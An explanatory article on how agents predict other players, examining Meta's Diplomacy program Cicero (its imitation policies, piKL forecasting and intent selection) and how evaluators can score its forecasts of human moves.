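# Explicit intent prediction and implicit anticipation: what evaluators can verify in Cicero and in end-to-end agents

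## What it means for an agent to predict people, and why Diplomacy is a test case

Programs that negotiate, drive in traffic or play games with people do better when their actions fit what those people are about to do. The study of how a program can form expectations about others is called agent modelling, or opponent modelling where it grew out of competitive games. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction, such as that agent's next action, its goal or the class of behaviour it belongs to. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is the best documented program that makes such predictions while talking with people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

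Suppose two programs each play a board game against the same person, Anna. On the same turn, each moves an army into a province just as Anna's garrison leaves, and captures it. One of them, the forecasting program, has a component that estimated before the move that the garrison would leave with probability 0.8. The other is a single network that takes in the position and outputs a move, and its designers included no component to represent a forecast of what Anna will do.

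An observer can score the forecasting program's forecasts against what Anna did over a few hundred turns. The observer can also delete one of Anna's messages from the input to see whether the 0.8 forecast changes, or overwrite the 0.8 with 0.1 to see whether the army still advances. With the single network, the observer has only inputs and moves to work with, and the capture has several possible explanations: some internal quantity may track Anna's likely retreat, the network may advance in every position of that shape because garrisons there usually leave, or the capture may have been luck. The forecasting program's capture is also ambiguous, because the program might have advanced whatever its forecast was.

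### Terms

An *explicit predictor* is a component, trained or computed separately, whose output is a forecast of another party's actions and which an evaluator can read and test alone. It need not be sophisticated. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player forecasts the other from a running count of the other's past choices, and that count is already an explicit predictor. *Implicit anticipation* is behaviour fitted to what others will do, in a system with no component that outputs a forecast. It is all one can hope for from an *end-to-end policy*: one trained network that maps observations to actions or messages, with no designed intermediate forecast. (A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation.)

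Earlier papers distinguish explicit from implicit modelling in roughly the same way, though for different reasons. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bases the distinction on what the designers set out to learn. Explicit modelling builds something that directly predicts the opponent's actions or other attributes, while under implicit modelling the agent maximises its own expected reward without having to identify the opponent's strategy. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) follows Spronck in calling a model explicit if the description of the opponent exists separately from the decision-making process. The second criterion matters more to an evaluator, because a forecast that exists separately can be extracted and checked.

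Two ingredients of modern agents are hard to classify as either explicit prediction or implicit anticipation. *Behavioural cloning* is supervised training of a model to reproduce recorded human actions. The resulting model is a policy when the agent plays the moves it produces, and an explicit predictor when the agent uses it to forecast another player's moves. A *value function* is a network that estimates each player's expected final score from a position. It doesn't forecast anyone's next action, but its estimates depend on how players behaved in the games it learned from, so it contains some anticipation that nobody can read as a forecast.

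### The four claims

The claim that an agent models people is several claims. An explicit predictor returns $p(a \mid s, e)$, where $a$ is the action a person takes, $s$ is the situation as everyone can see it, and $e$ is the evidence about that person, such as messages and earlier conduct. The following must hold.

1. Accuracy. The forecasts beat baselines that ignore the particular person: on average $p(a \mid s, e)$ gives more probability to what the person did than some $b(a \mid s)$ does. A waiter who expects every table to order coffee will be right most evenings without having noticed anyone.
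2. Right evidence. The forecasts move with evidence of the person's plan, and not with its mere correlates. A dog that expects a walk whenever its owner puts on boots is wrong on the day the owner is only taking out the rubbish.
3. Use. The agent's choices depend on the forecasts. A man may be able to explain exactly why his sister will hate a surprise party, and book one anyway.
4. Transfer. All of this holds for new people and new situations. A barista who knows what each regular drinks before work may have no idea what the same people want on a Saturday, let alone what a stranger wants.

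An agent can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, its predictions can look accurate even when they don't rest on the right evidence. Meta's 2022 announcement *CICERO* gives the hypothetical example of a player who writes to an agent that he is glad they agreed it would move its unit out of Paris. In recorded games, people send such messages only after a real agreement. A model trained purely by imitation may therefore assign a higher probability to leaving Paris because of the message alone, and an agent that follows the model may make an obvious mistake. The same model could still look accurate on ordinary games, where the message and the agreement do occur together.

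In some studies, language models predict what another agent will do but don't use the prediction. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests for *theory of mind* (the ability to track what others believe and want), separates literal theory of mind, which is predicting another agent's behavior, from functional theory of mind, which is choosing suitable actions in response to that behavior. It describes open-source models that predict well but fail to adapt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example with GPT-4, now an older model, in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players prefer different concerts but would each rather go together than alone. GPT-4 could state the sensible solution of taking turns when asked, but didn't follow it when playing.

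Use is also harder to observe than it looks. An agent that uses its forecast picks the action $x$ that maximises

$$\sum_a p(a \mid s, e)\, u(x, a),$$

where $u(x, a)$ is what the agent gains if it does $x$ and the person does $a$. If some $x$ is best whatever the person does, changing $p$ will change nothing, even in an agent built exactly as it should be. So evidence of use has to come from situations in which different forecasts call for different actions. *Position* makes a further point that matters for the single network: adapting to others does not require an explicit model of them. The lack of a readable forecast is no proof that anticipation is missing.

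*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Ullman's 2023 experiments on whether success at false-belief tasks transfers to altered versions. In these tasks, the test-taker must keep track of a story character's false belief. GPT-3.5 passed the original task, but when Ullman altered the story so that the character's belief was different, the model often failed to register the difference. GPT-3.5 is obsolete and its failures are no guide to current systems, but the pattern is still worth checking for, because a pass on a familiar version may be weak evidence of how a model will do on the next one.

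### The rules of Diplomacy that matter here

Diplomacy has no dice, and players can achieve little without the consent of others. Seven players each control a European power from before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Before each movement turn, the players talk privately in pairs. They may promise anything, but no promise is binding. They then all submit their orders simultaneously, one for each unit.

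All units are equally strong, so a lone attack on an occupied region normally ends in a standoff. A unit can instead stay where it is and *support* another unit's move or defence, adding its strength to that unit's, even if the other unit belongs to a different player. The side with more support wins. Support has no effect unless it exactly matches the supported unit's order.

A player who wants a neighbour's support for an attack on Belgium must judge whether the neighbour will write the promised order, while the neighbour must judge whether the attack will happen. Diplomacy appeals to researchers because each turn leaves a record of what players said they would do and what they then ordered. Much of the earlier work used no-press Diplomacy, in which players communicate only through their moves.

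### Why self-play need not suit people

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. In finite two-player zero-sum games, some self-play algorithms converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average if the game is balanced. A program with such a policy doesn't need to know anything about its human opponent. This guarantee no longer holds in games where players have to cooperate.

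Supports show why. Let allies A and B be able to take a province if one attacks and the other supports, and let each get 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| | B supports A | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A supports B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both successful cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither ally gains by changing only its own choice. Copies of a program that have settled on "A attacks" always succeed with one another but always fail with people who are used to B attacking. More self-play will not correct this, because the copies never fail when they play each other.

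*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such clashes lower an agent's score. Its agent, DORA, learned the game without human data. In a two-player version, where alliances are impossible, DORA took 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, one DORA played six copies of SearchBot, an agent that starts from human games. DORA scored 11.0%, below an equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. The clearest evidence comes from two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed. When one copy of each run played six copies of the other, they scored 7.5% and 3.2%. A difference in skill can hardly explain why both fell so far below an equal share.

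These opponents were programs that had learned from people, not people themselves. A strong agent can also do well despite using different conventions from its opponents. DORA, for example, scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker imitator of human play. But Bakhtin and colleagues report in the Cicero paper that self-play also did poorly in games with several human players. Language makes the problem worse. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that an agent trained from scratch in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

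Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, is a serious counterexample because self-play with deliberately varied partners has produced good coordination with humans there. The Cicero paper argues that no feasible variety of partners covers the enormous number of equally good conventions that a language allows. That seems right for Diplomacy when players can talk, and it is why Meta says cooperation requires a model of what humans will actually do.

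### What Cicero's league result can and cannot settle

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous games in a blitz league on webDiplomacy.net, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Nobody told the other players in advance that one participant was a program. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five, behind a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

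If nobody had won outright by the end of the game year 1908, each player received a share proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. The shares in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% leaves 74.2% for the other six seats, or 12.4% each. "More than double the human average" is therefore the same result as 1.8 times an equal one-seventh share.

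That is a strong record, but good orders raise an agent's score however it arrives at them. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) introduced SearchBot, which ranked in the top 2% of human players on a Diplomacy website in no-press Diplomacy, a version without messages. SearchBot started from a policy that approximates human play in general and improved on it by search. An agent can evidently play well by expecting typical play and calculating well. But no-press is a different game from the one Cicero was built for, and in simulations Cicero scored lower when it sent no messages.

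Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied communication directly in 24 further games between people and Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Before each round of talks, the researchers had the human players enter the orders they were planning. They counted a player as persuaded when the final orders contained a suggested action that the plan had lacked. Cicero's attempts to persuade humans succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for humans' attempts to persuade each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy more than on communication. Part of the gap may be distrust, since the players knew that a program was in the game and grew fairly good at spotting it. Persuading people also differs from predicting them, but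 the result still suggests that winning at Diplomacy isn't enough to show that an agent understands the other players.

So the league result doesn't show whether Cicero's forecasts were accurate. It also doesn't show whether they followed an ally's plan or just friendly phrases, since both kinds of forecast would score about the same as long as friendly phrases usually come with friendly plans. Nor does it show whether the forecasts affected Cicero's orders, because an agent with a good tactical engine could win without using them. It also leaves open whether the forecasts would transfer to other settings, because Cicero's training data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy.net, the same site that hosted the league. A poor record would have been just as inconclusive, since an agent can predict people well and plan badly.

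Diplomacy is still used to test newer systems, and it is still hard to tell from a score how well an agent predicts people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a harness in which any general language model can negotiate and play. In its benchmark, the model under test always plays France against six copies of one fixed language model, so a high score doesn't even reflect play against people. Cicero at least has components that forecast what particular humans will do, and an evaluator can check those forecasts turn by turn, regardless of who won.

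## Finding the parts of Cicero that predict people

To check Cicero's forecasts, an evaluator first has to find the component that makes them. In the main paper, Bakhtin and colleagues use the name "the intent model" for a network that labelled the training data. Cicero doesn't run this network during a game, so it isn't the component that makes the forecasts, although its name suggests that it predicts what other players intend.

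In Cicero, an *intent* is a set of planned orders for the sender and recipient of a message, not a mental state. A message has intent $z$ if $z$ is the most likely set of orders that the two players would submit, on this turn and a few later ones, if neither sent another message. The intent of a message to France can therefore include orders that France later refuses.

### The networks and what they output

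Bakhtin and colleagues list eleven kinds of network in their supplement. Four never run in a game. These are the "intent model" (the supplement uses the clearer name *intent annotation model*), a group of deliberately weak models that wrote bad messages for training the message filters, and two networks that supported the self-play training. Of the other seven, one writes messages, one decides whether to write to a given player, one is an ensemble that rejects bad drafts, and one is the value function, which doesn't see the dialogue. The remaining three output orders. They are the *imitation intent model*, the *anchor policy* and a policy that ignores dialogue.

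During play, a planning algorithm called piKL uses the anchor policy and the value function to compute the forecast that Cicero finally acts on. This forecast isn't on the list because no network outputs it.

| Component | Input | Output | Learned from | Runs in a game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent annotation model | Board, recent orders, dialogue up to one message, invented agreement | Orders that the message is about | Orders in human games, minus turns with likely lies | No |
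| Imitation intent model | Board, recent orders, dialogue so far | Orders that a human's next message would be about | The annotation model's labels | Yes, to help choose what to propose |
| Anchor policy | Board, recent orders, dialogue so far | Probabilities of each player's orders | Orders in human games | Yes, as the start of planning |
| Dialogue-free policy | Board, recent orders, any orders taken as given | Joint probabilities of all players' orders | Self-play held close to human play | Yes, to fill in players outside a conversation |
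| piKL forecast | Anchor policy, value function, dialogue-free policy | Adjusted probabilities of another player's orders | Nothing; piKL computes it during play | Yes, as the basis for Cicero's own orders |

The anchor policy, the dialogue-free policy and the piKL forecast are explicit predictors, since each returns probabilities for another player's orders. The outputs of the annotation model and the imitation intent model concern the content of messages, though they look like predictions of play because they are orders in the same notation.

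### How the annotation model labels a message

Cicero's designers wanted a language model they could steer by giving it a plan. Training one required many messages paired with the plans behind them. They had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games, but none were labeled with the orders they were about.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue against substituting the orders that players submitted at the end of the turn, because a message may be a lie and later messages may change the plan. In their example of a changed plan, England asks whether its fleet in the North Sea should support the French unit in Belgium. France answers that this unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move instead. Both players then order the attack on Holland. A model that saw England's first message, which was about defending Belgium, paired with an attack on Holland would learn the wrong connection.

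To get better labels, the researchers trained a network to predict a player's orders from the dialogue, the board, recent orders and some facts about the game. They started from BART-large, a language model they had already trained on Diplomacy conversations. The network writes the orders as text, from the current turn through the next movement turn.

They also dropped training turns in which somebody had probably lied. Nobody had marked the lies, so the researchers looked for them indirectly, through the complaints that a lie would provoke. For a turn with dialogue $D_t$ that leads to position $s_{t+1}$, the lie score is

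$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t).$$

Here $M$ is a set of messages such as "you lied to me last turn", and $P_{i \to j}$ is a dialogue model's estimate of the probability that player $i$ opens the next turn by sending message $m$ to player $j$. A turn gets a high score if at least one player has good reason to complain to another. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They chose that cut-off themselves, so it is not an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy. The score tends to miss lies that the victim never notices.

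The trained network labels a message using an altered version of the conversation. Suppose A has just written to B. To label A's orders, the researchers kept only the messages A had sent or received up to that point. To label B's orders, they kept only the messages between A and B, so that B appears to be coordinating with nobody else. In both cases they then added two invented messages, one from A to B and one from B to A, reading "I've entered those orders." The orders the network predicts from this altered conversation become the label. England's opening question therefore gets the label "the North Sea supports Belgium, and Belgium holds", as if France had said yes.

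To test the labels, the authors wrote down by hand the orders expressed in 194 messages. They then counted how often the predicted orders contained the ones they had written down. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", a prediction counts as correct if it includes that move. The score rose with each addition to the method:

| Version of the annotation model | Predictions that contain the hand-labelled orders |
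|---|---|
| Base model | 77% |
| + start from a model trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| + invented agreement messages | 93% |
| + training without likely lies | 97% |

With 194 messages, the final score means about six were mislabelled, and the last improvement comes from about eight messages. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 93% to 99%. The labelling is still good, but the test measures whether the label matches what the message says. It didn't compare the labels with what the players later did.

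Two of the improvements would be bad ideas in a forecasting model. Adding an invented agreement makes the network predict as if France had agreed, when France may be about to refuse. Removing likely lies from the training data leads the network to predict that people will do what they say, in a game where they often don't. In the North Sea example, the label is correct even though the French unit goes somewhere else. The 97% figure attached to the phrase "intent model" doesn't measure how well Cicero predicts people.

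During play, a message filter checks draft messages using what the supplement describes as a "dialogue-conditional action prediction model". That description fits both the annotation model and the anchor policy. According to the supplement's list, the annotation model isn't used in games, so the filter probably uses the anchor policy.

### The imitation intent model: what a person would bring up

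The imitation intent model has the same architecture and training set-up as the annotation model, but it predicts the label of the next message from the board and the conversation so far, before anyone has written that message.

In a game, Cicero writes the next message, so the model estimates what a human in Cicero's seat would now raise with, say, France, including what that human would ask France to do. If the model gives 0.9 to French support for an attack on Belgium, a human would very likely bring up that support, though France may not intend to give it.

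Players' messages and actions probably differ most when the players are hostile. Bakhtin and colleagues note that hostile players may rarely state their plans honestly. A model of what people write about will therefore presumably underestimate how likely surprise attacks are.

An evaluator could test whether this model predicts the topics of real human messages. But the topic labels would come from the annotation model, so the test would measure how well one model predicts another model's labels. It would be a useful check on whether Cicero talks like a human player, but that isn't one of the four claims.

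### The anchor policy: what people did in similar games

The anchor policy is the first component that predicts what people will do, which is what an evaluator cares about. The researchers trained it by behavioural cloning on human games, with the board, recent orders and the dialogue as input. Like the annotation model, it started from a BART-large model already trained on Diplomacy conversations.

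The annotation model is trained to predict a player's orders from that player's own messages, while the anchor policy is trained to predict the orders of all seven players from the messages that just one of them has seen. In the supplement's example, England predicts Austria's winter build in Budapest and its orders for the following spring. England knows what Austria wrote to England but not what Austria wrote to Italy, and Cicero has the same partial view of everyone it plays against.

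The supplement does not describe removing likely lies from the anchor policy's training data. Broken promises therefore stay in the data, and a model that fits it well should give them some probability. Apart from a five-level skill rating, the listed inputs contain nothing about anyone's earlier games, so the anchor policy can otherwise use only what a person has written to Cicero and recently ordered in the current game.

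Like any model trained by pure imitation, the anchor policy can be misled by a false claim in a message, which is one reason Cicero adds planning to it.

### From the anchor policy to the piKL forecast

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, which is based on the idea that people mostly do what an imitation model predicts but lean towards actions that benefit them. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

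A player with several units has too many possible combinations of orders for piKL to examine them all, so Cicero first makes a short list for each player. It samples 30 combinations from the anchor policy. It also draws up to 1,024 from the dialogue-free policy and keeps the 30 most likely. The dialogue-free policy takes less compute to run and can contribute strong moves that people seldom play. The anchor policy then rates all 60, and Cicero keeps the top 35. When it is preparing a message, it also adds one combination from the imitation intent model to its own list and to the recipient's. Any combination left off the list gets probability zero in the forecast, so if the player chooses it, the forecast's logarithmic score is negative infinity.

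Cicero then plans with each of the other six players separately, because if it ran piKL on all seven players at once, every player in the calculation would react to conversations that only two of them had seen. If Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France shouldn't adjust to it. So a run with France starts from anchor policies based on the conversation between Cicero and France. The dialogue-free policy supplies orders for the remaining five players, given what Cicero and France do. That policy has learned which players' orders tend to go together in human games, so it can partly account for private agreements that Cicero hasn't seen.

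A run has 256 rounds. In each round, Cicero and France each draw a combination of orders from their current policies, and the dialogue-free policy supplies the other powers' orders. The value function estimates the final scores from the resulting position, and both policies shift towards orders that have done well.

The run needs a policy for Cicero as well as one for France. Meta describes the starting version of Cicero's policy as a prediction of what the other players think Cicero will do. Game records contain players' orders and messages but not their expectations, so an evaluator has nothing to score this prediction against.

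#### The formulas

Each player in the calculation is trying to score well without straying too far from the anchor policy. For player $i$ with policy $\pi_i$, anchor policy $\tau_i$ and expected final score $u_i$, piKL uses the modified utility

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)},$$

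where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. The divergence is zero when a player's policy equals the anchor policy. It grows as the policy moves probability to actions that the anchor policy considers unlikely. The number $\lambda$ sets how much such a departure costs.

Let $Q(a)$ be the average score that action $a$ would have earned against the others' play so far in the run. Suppose for a moment that $Q$ is fixed. To find the best policy, we maximise $\sum_a \pi(a) Q(a) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum,

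$$Q(a) - \lambda \left( \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1 \right)$$

must be the same for every action, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would help. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a) \exp\!\left( \frac{Q(a)}{\lambda} \right).$$

piKL applies this rule in every round with the latest $Q$, and its forecast is the average of the policies over the rounds. Cicero's version also has a damping term that shrinks as the rounds go by. Bakhtin and colleagues report that leaving it out doesn't seem to change performance much.

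For two actions, the rule is easiest to read as odds:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{attack})}{\pi(\text{keep})} = \frac{\tau(\text{attack})}{\tau(\text{keep})} \exp\!\left( \frac{Q(\text{attack}) - Q(\text{keep})}{\lambda} \right).$$

So $\lambda$ is the gain in expected score that multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. When $\lambda$ is large, a player sticks to the anchor policy almost regardless of the gain, but when it is small, a slight advantage is enough to change the forecast completely. Jacob and colleagues point out that if the anchor policy gives every action the same probability, piKL converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more expected score. The anchor policy adds information about which actions people favour to begin with.

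#### A promise and a tempting attack

Suppose France has promised to leave Cicero's border alone. The anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.8 to keeping the promise and 0.2 to attacking, so the odds of an attack start at 0.25. The value function estimates that France will finish with 0.14 of the game's total score if it keeps the promise and 0.17 if it attacks, a gain of 0.03.

At $\lambda = 0.3$, the gain multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1}$, or 1.1, and the attack's probability is about 22%. At $\lambda = 0.03$, it multiplies them by $e$, and the probability is 40%. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it multiplies them by $e^3$, or about 20, and the probability is 83%.

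Cicero doesn't commit to a single $\lambda$. It uses six values with equal probability, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. With $Q$ held fixed and the damping term left out, they give:

| $\lambda$ | Forecast probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.096 | 25% |
| 0.031 | 40% |
| 0.0098 | 84% |
| 0.0031 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |
| Average | 62% |

The anchor policy predicted that France would keep its word, but the piKL forecast is an attack. France sent no messages in between, and the whole change comes from the value function's estimate that France would gain three percentage points by attacking. An evaluator who says that "Cicero predicted" something therefore has to specify which forecast they mean.

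The adjustment can also lower the predicted probability of an attack. If attacking would leave France with only 0.11, the same calculation cuts the probability from 20% to about 7%. This is how Cicero discounts moves that look foolish for the player making them. But people sometimes make such moves anyway, for instance to punish an ally who betrayed them, and the two largest values of $\lambda$ keep the forecast from ruling that out.

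In a real run, $Q$ can change. If Cicero's policy in the calculation shifts towards guarding the border, the attack becomes less profitable and its probability falls again. The 62% illustrates the formula, and Cicero might forecast a different probability in this position.

#### Why there are six values

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* introduced the version of piKL with several values of $\lambda$ and suggested two interpretations. Each value can represent a type of player, from habitual to calculating, when nobody knows which type they are facing. Alternatively, the mixture can be seen as a way to make the forecast less extreme. In the example, $\lambda = 0.001$ alone would make an attack almost certain, while the mixture gives the promise a 38% chance of being kept.

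Cicero also adjusts all six values to the situation. It multiplies them by

$$\frac{1}{0.05}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var} + 0.01^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the player's estimated score over 100 simulated continuations up to the next turn with negotiation and movement. If the standard deviation is 0.05, which is typical at the start of a game, the factor is about 1. If it is 0.10, the factor is about 2, and the probability of an attack in the example drops from 62% to 54%. On the first turn, Cicero multiplies the values by a further 10 so that the forecasts reflect the variety of human openings. Without the variance adjustment, that would bring the attack down to 35%.

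Bakhtin and colleagues say that the variance adjustment came from an informal observation that people may care less about a given difference in value when the possible outcomes vary more. That is plausible, but the designers wrote this assumption about people into the program by hand. The adjustment can move a forecast by several percentage points without any new evidence about the person.

#### Does the adjustment make the forecast better?

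The evidence that piKL predicts people better than imitation does is weaker for Diplomacy than for other games. In chess, Jacob and colleagues combined an imitation model of strong amateurs with a related form of search and raised the share of human moves it predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, the share rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. In no-press Diplomacy, they found that piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ scored 1.4 times as much as imitation but predicted human orders only about as accurately.

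In the Cicero supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues cite Jacob and colleagues' work for the claim that piKL models strong human players better than imitation alone, including in Diplomacy. This claim goes further than Jacob and colleagues' own summary. Cicero's anchor policy also takes dialogue as input, so results from games without messages may not carry over in either direction. The safest approach is to score both the anchor policy and the piKL forecast as candidate predictors.

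Cicero has no separate component that judges whether a message is deceptive. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it relies on the anchor policy, which takes the message as input, and on whether breaking the promise would benefit the sender. The difference between the two forecasts, 42 percentage points in the example, is therefore the closest measure of distrust available to an evaluator. A large difference means that France has something to gain by attacking, but not that Cicero has detected anything suspicious in France's message.

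### How Cicero chooses its own orders

Planning with each player separately produces six forecasts, but the players' orders aren't independent. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero doesn't know which. The forecasts for France and Germany may each correctly give the two options equal probability. If Cicero combined these forecasts as though they were independent, it would expect Germany to support a move France isn't making half the time.

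To correct this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders from the separate forecasts and gives each combination $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a)}{\prod_j \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_j)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the dialogue-free policy. The weight compares how likely that policy considers the whole combination with how likely it would be if everyone acted independently. If the policy has France and Germany always matching, with either province equally likely, the matching combinations get a weight of $0.5/0.25 = 2$ and the others get 0.

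The correction comes entirely from a policy that is not given the dialogue. This step lets Cicero account for neighbours like France and Germany often coordinating, but it cannot use a hint in France's messages about what the two have agreed.

Cicero then picks the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

The first part is Cicero's expected score against the combined forecast. The second mildly favours actions to which the anchor policy assigns a high probability, given what Cicero has told people. If the anchor policy assigns one action a probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, Cicero will take the less likely action when its expected score is at least 0.007 higher, or 0.7 percentage points of the game's score.

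Most of the values of $\lambda$ that Cicero attributes to other people are larger than 0.003, so it assumes that people will usually stay closer to convention than it does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that a good partner should respond well to how people play, which doesn't require playing exactly like them. The other players also don't know how far the agent is willing to depart from convention, so the forecast shouldn't have them react as if they did.

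### From a forecast to an intent and a message

An intent has one half for Cicero and one for the recipient. Cicero's half is the action it currently plans to play. Bakhtin and colleagues say this makes its messages as honest as possible and helps with coordination, at the risk of revealing a planned attack. The message filters are meant to reduce that risk.

Cicero chooses the recipient's half partly for its own benefit, so that half is not a prediction. Cicero first looks for actions that are at least a tenth as probable as the top action under both the piKL forecast and the imitation intent model. Among those, it picks the one that gives Cicero the highest expected score. If no action passes both tests, it takes the most probable action under the imitation intent model.

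In the France example, Cicero forecasts a 62% chance of an attack and a 38% chance that France keeps its promise. Both actions pass the first test, because the threshold is 6.2%. Suppose the imitation intent model gives 95% to "keep promise" and 5% to "attack", since people rarely write to a neighbour to suggest that it attack them. The attack then fails the second test, where the threshold is 9.5%. The intent for the next message to France will therefore contain "keep promise", even though Cicero forecasts that an attack is more likely. If the attack had also passed, Cicero would presumably still have chosen the promise, because it is better for Cicero. Someone who read the intent in Cicero's logs as a prediction would wrongly conclude that Cicero expected France to keep its promise.

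The recipient's half is better understood as a proposal for something that the recipient might plausibly do, that a person might plausibly suggest, and that would suit Cicero. For later turns, Cicero uses the imitation intent model to continue the plan, because the future position is too uncertain to justify careful planning.

The finished intent goes to the dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. It was trained on human messages, each paired with a label from the annotation model, so it learned what people write when they have a given plan. In a game, Cicero's own plan replaces the label. Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect in a position where Cicero plays England. When the plan is to land an army in Belgium with French support, the model writes to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When the plan is to help France take Belgium, its message offers France support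 instead.

Two Diplomacy experts who co-wrote the paper rated messages in 126 positions that they had picked as interesting. They didn't know which version of the model had written each message. They found 93% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the model received an intent, and 83% when it received the board but no intent. The plan clearly affects the message, but these ratings don't measure whether the recipient goes along with it.

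### Which outputs to save

The outputs worth saving for an evaluation are the anchor policy's probabilities and the piKL forecast for each of the other players. The timing matters because Cicero revises its plans as it sends and receives messages, then submits the orders from the latest plan. In the blitz league, a separate machine handled the conversation with each player, and another updated the orders. To keep up with the pace, the machine writing to France didn't start again when a message arrived from Italy, so its messages could be based on a slightly older forecast than the orders were. The right forecast to compare with a player's orders is therefore the last one from the machine that chose Cicero's orders.

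Meta released Cicero's code, and Bakhtin and colleagues deposited the data behind the paper's figures and tables. For privacy reasons, the human messages from webDiplomacy.net aren't public, although Meta invited researchers to apply for access. Without that access, an outside evaluator can't repeat the training or check the forecasts on the original human conversations, and has to rely on the published figures or collect new games.

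## Scoring the forecasts against what people did

With the anchor policy's probabilities and the piKL forecast saved for every turn, an evaluator can begin testing the first claim, accuracy. After the players submit their orders, the evaluator looks up the probability each forecast gave to those orders and compares the result with a cruder forecast's score. If the test games involve people who were not in the model's training data, the same scores also provide some evidence about transfer.

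### What to settle before seeing the orders

The evaluator should save each forecast with a time stamp and the messages used to make it, and should not change it once the orders are in. The evaluator should also define the forecast events before then, because a definition written afterwards can be chosen to make an ambiguous move fit the forecast. "Attack", for example, isn't an order in Diplomacy, so the evaluator has to decide which combinations of orders count as one. A workable rule is that France attacks if any French unit moves into a province that Cicero owns or occupies, or supports such a move. The forecast probability of an attack is then the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that meet this rule.

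The same forecasts can also get different scores depending on whether the test counts single orders or whole combinations. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a unit has 26 valid orders on average, which gives a player with five units about 12 million combinations. A model that predicts each unit's order correctly 80% of the time would get all five right only 33% of the time if its errors were independent.

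Cicero's short list of 35 combinations also needs a repair, because a single turn with orders off the list would make the average logarithmic loss infinite. The evaluator can replace the forecast $p$ with

$$p'(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(a) + \varepsilon\, b(a),$$

where $b$ is a baseline that gives every legal combination some probability. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this costs at most 0.01 on turns where the list contained the right orders. If it didn't, and the baseline gave those orders one chance in a thousand, the loss is 11.5. It is worth reporting separately how often players chose something off the list, because better probabilities for the listed combinations wouldn't fix that.

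### Log loss, top choice and calibration

Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(a_n \mid s_n, e_n).$$

A lower log loss is better. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the forecast gave 100% to the event that occurred, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true frequency, so exaggerating a forecast does not improve the expected score.

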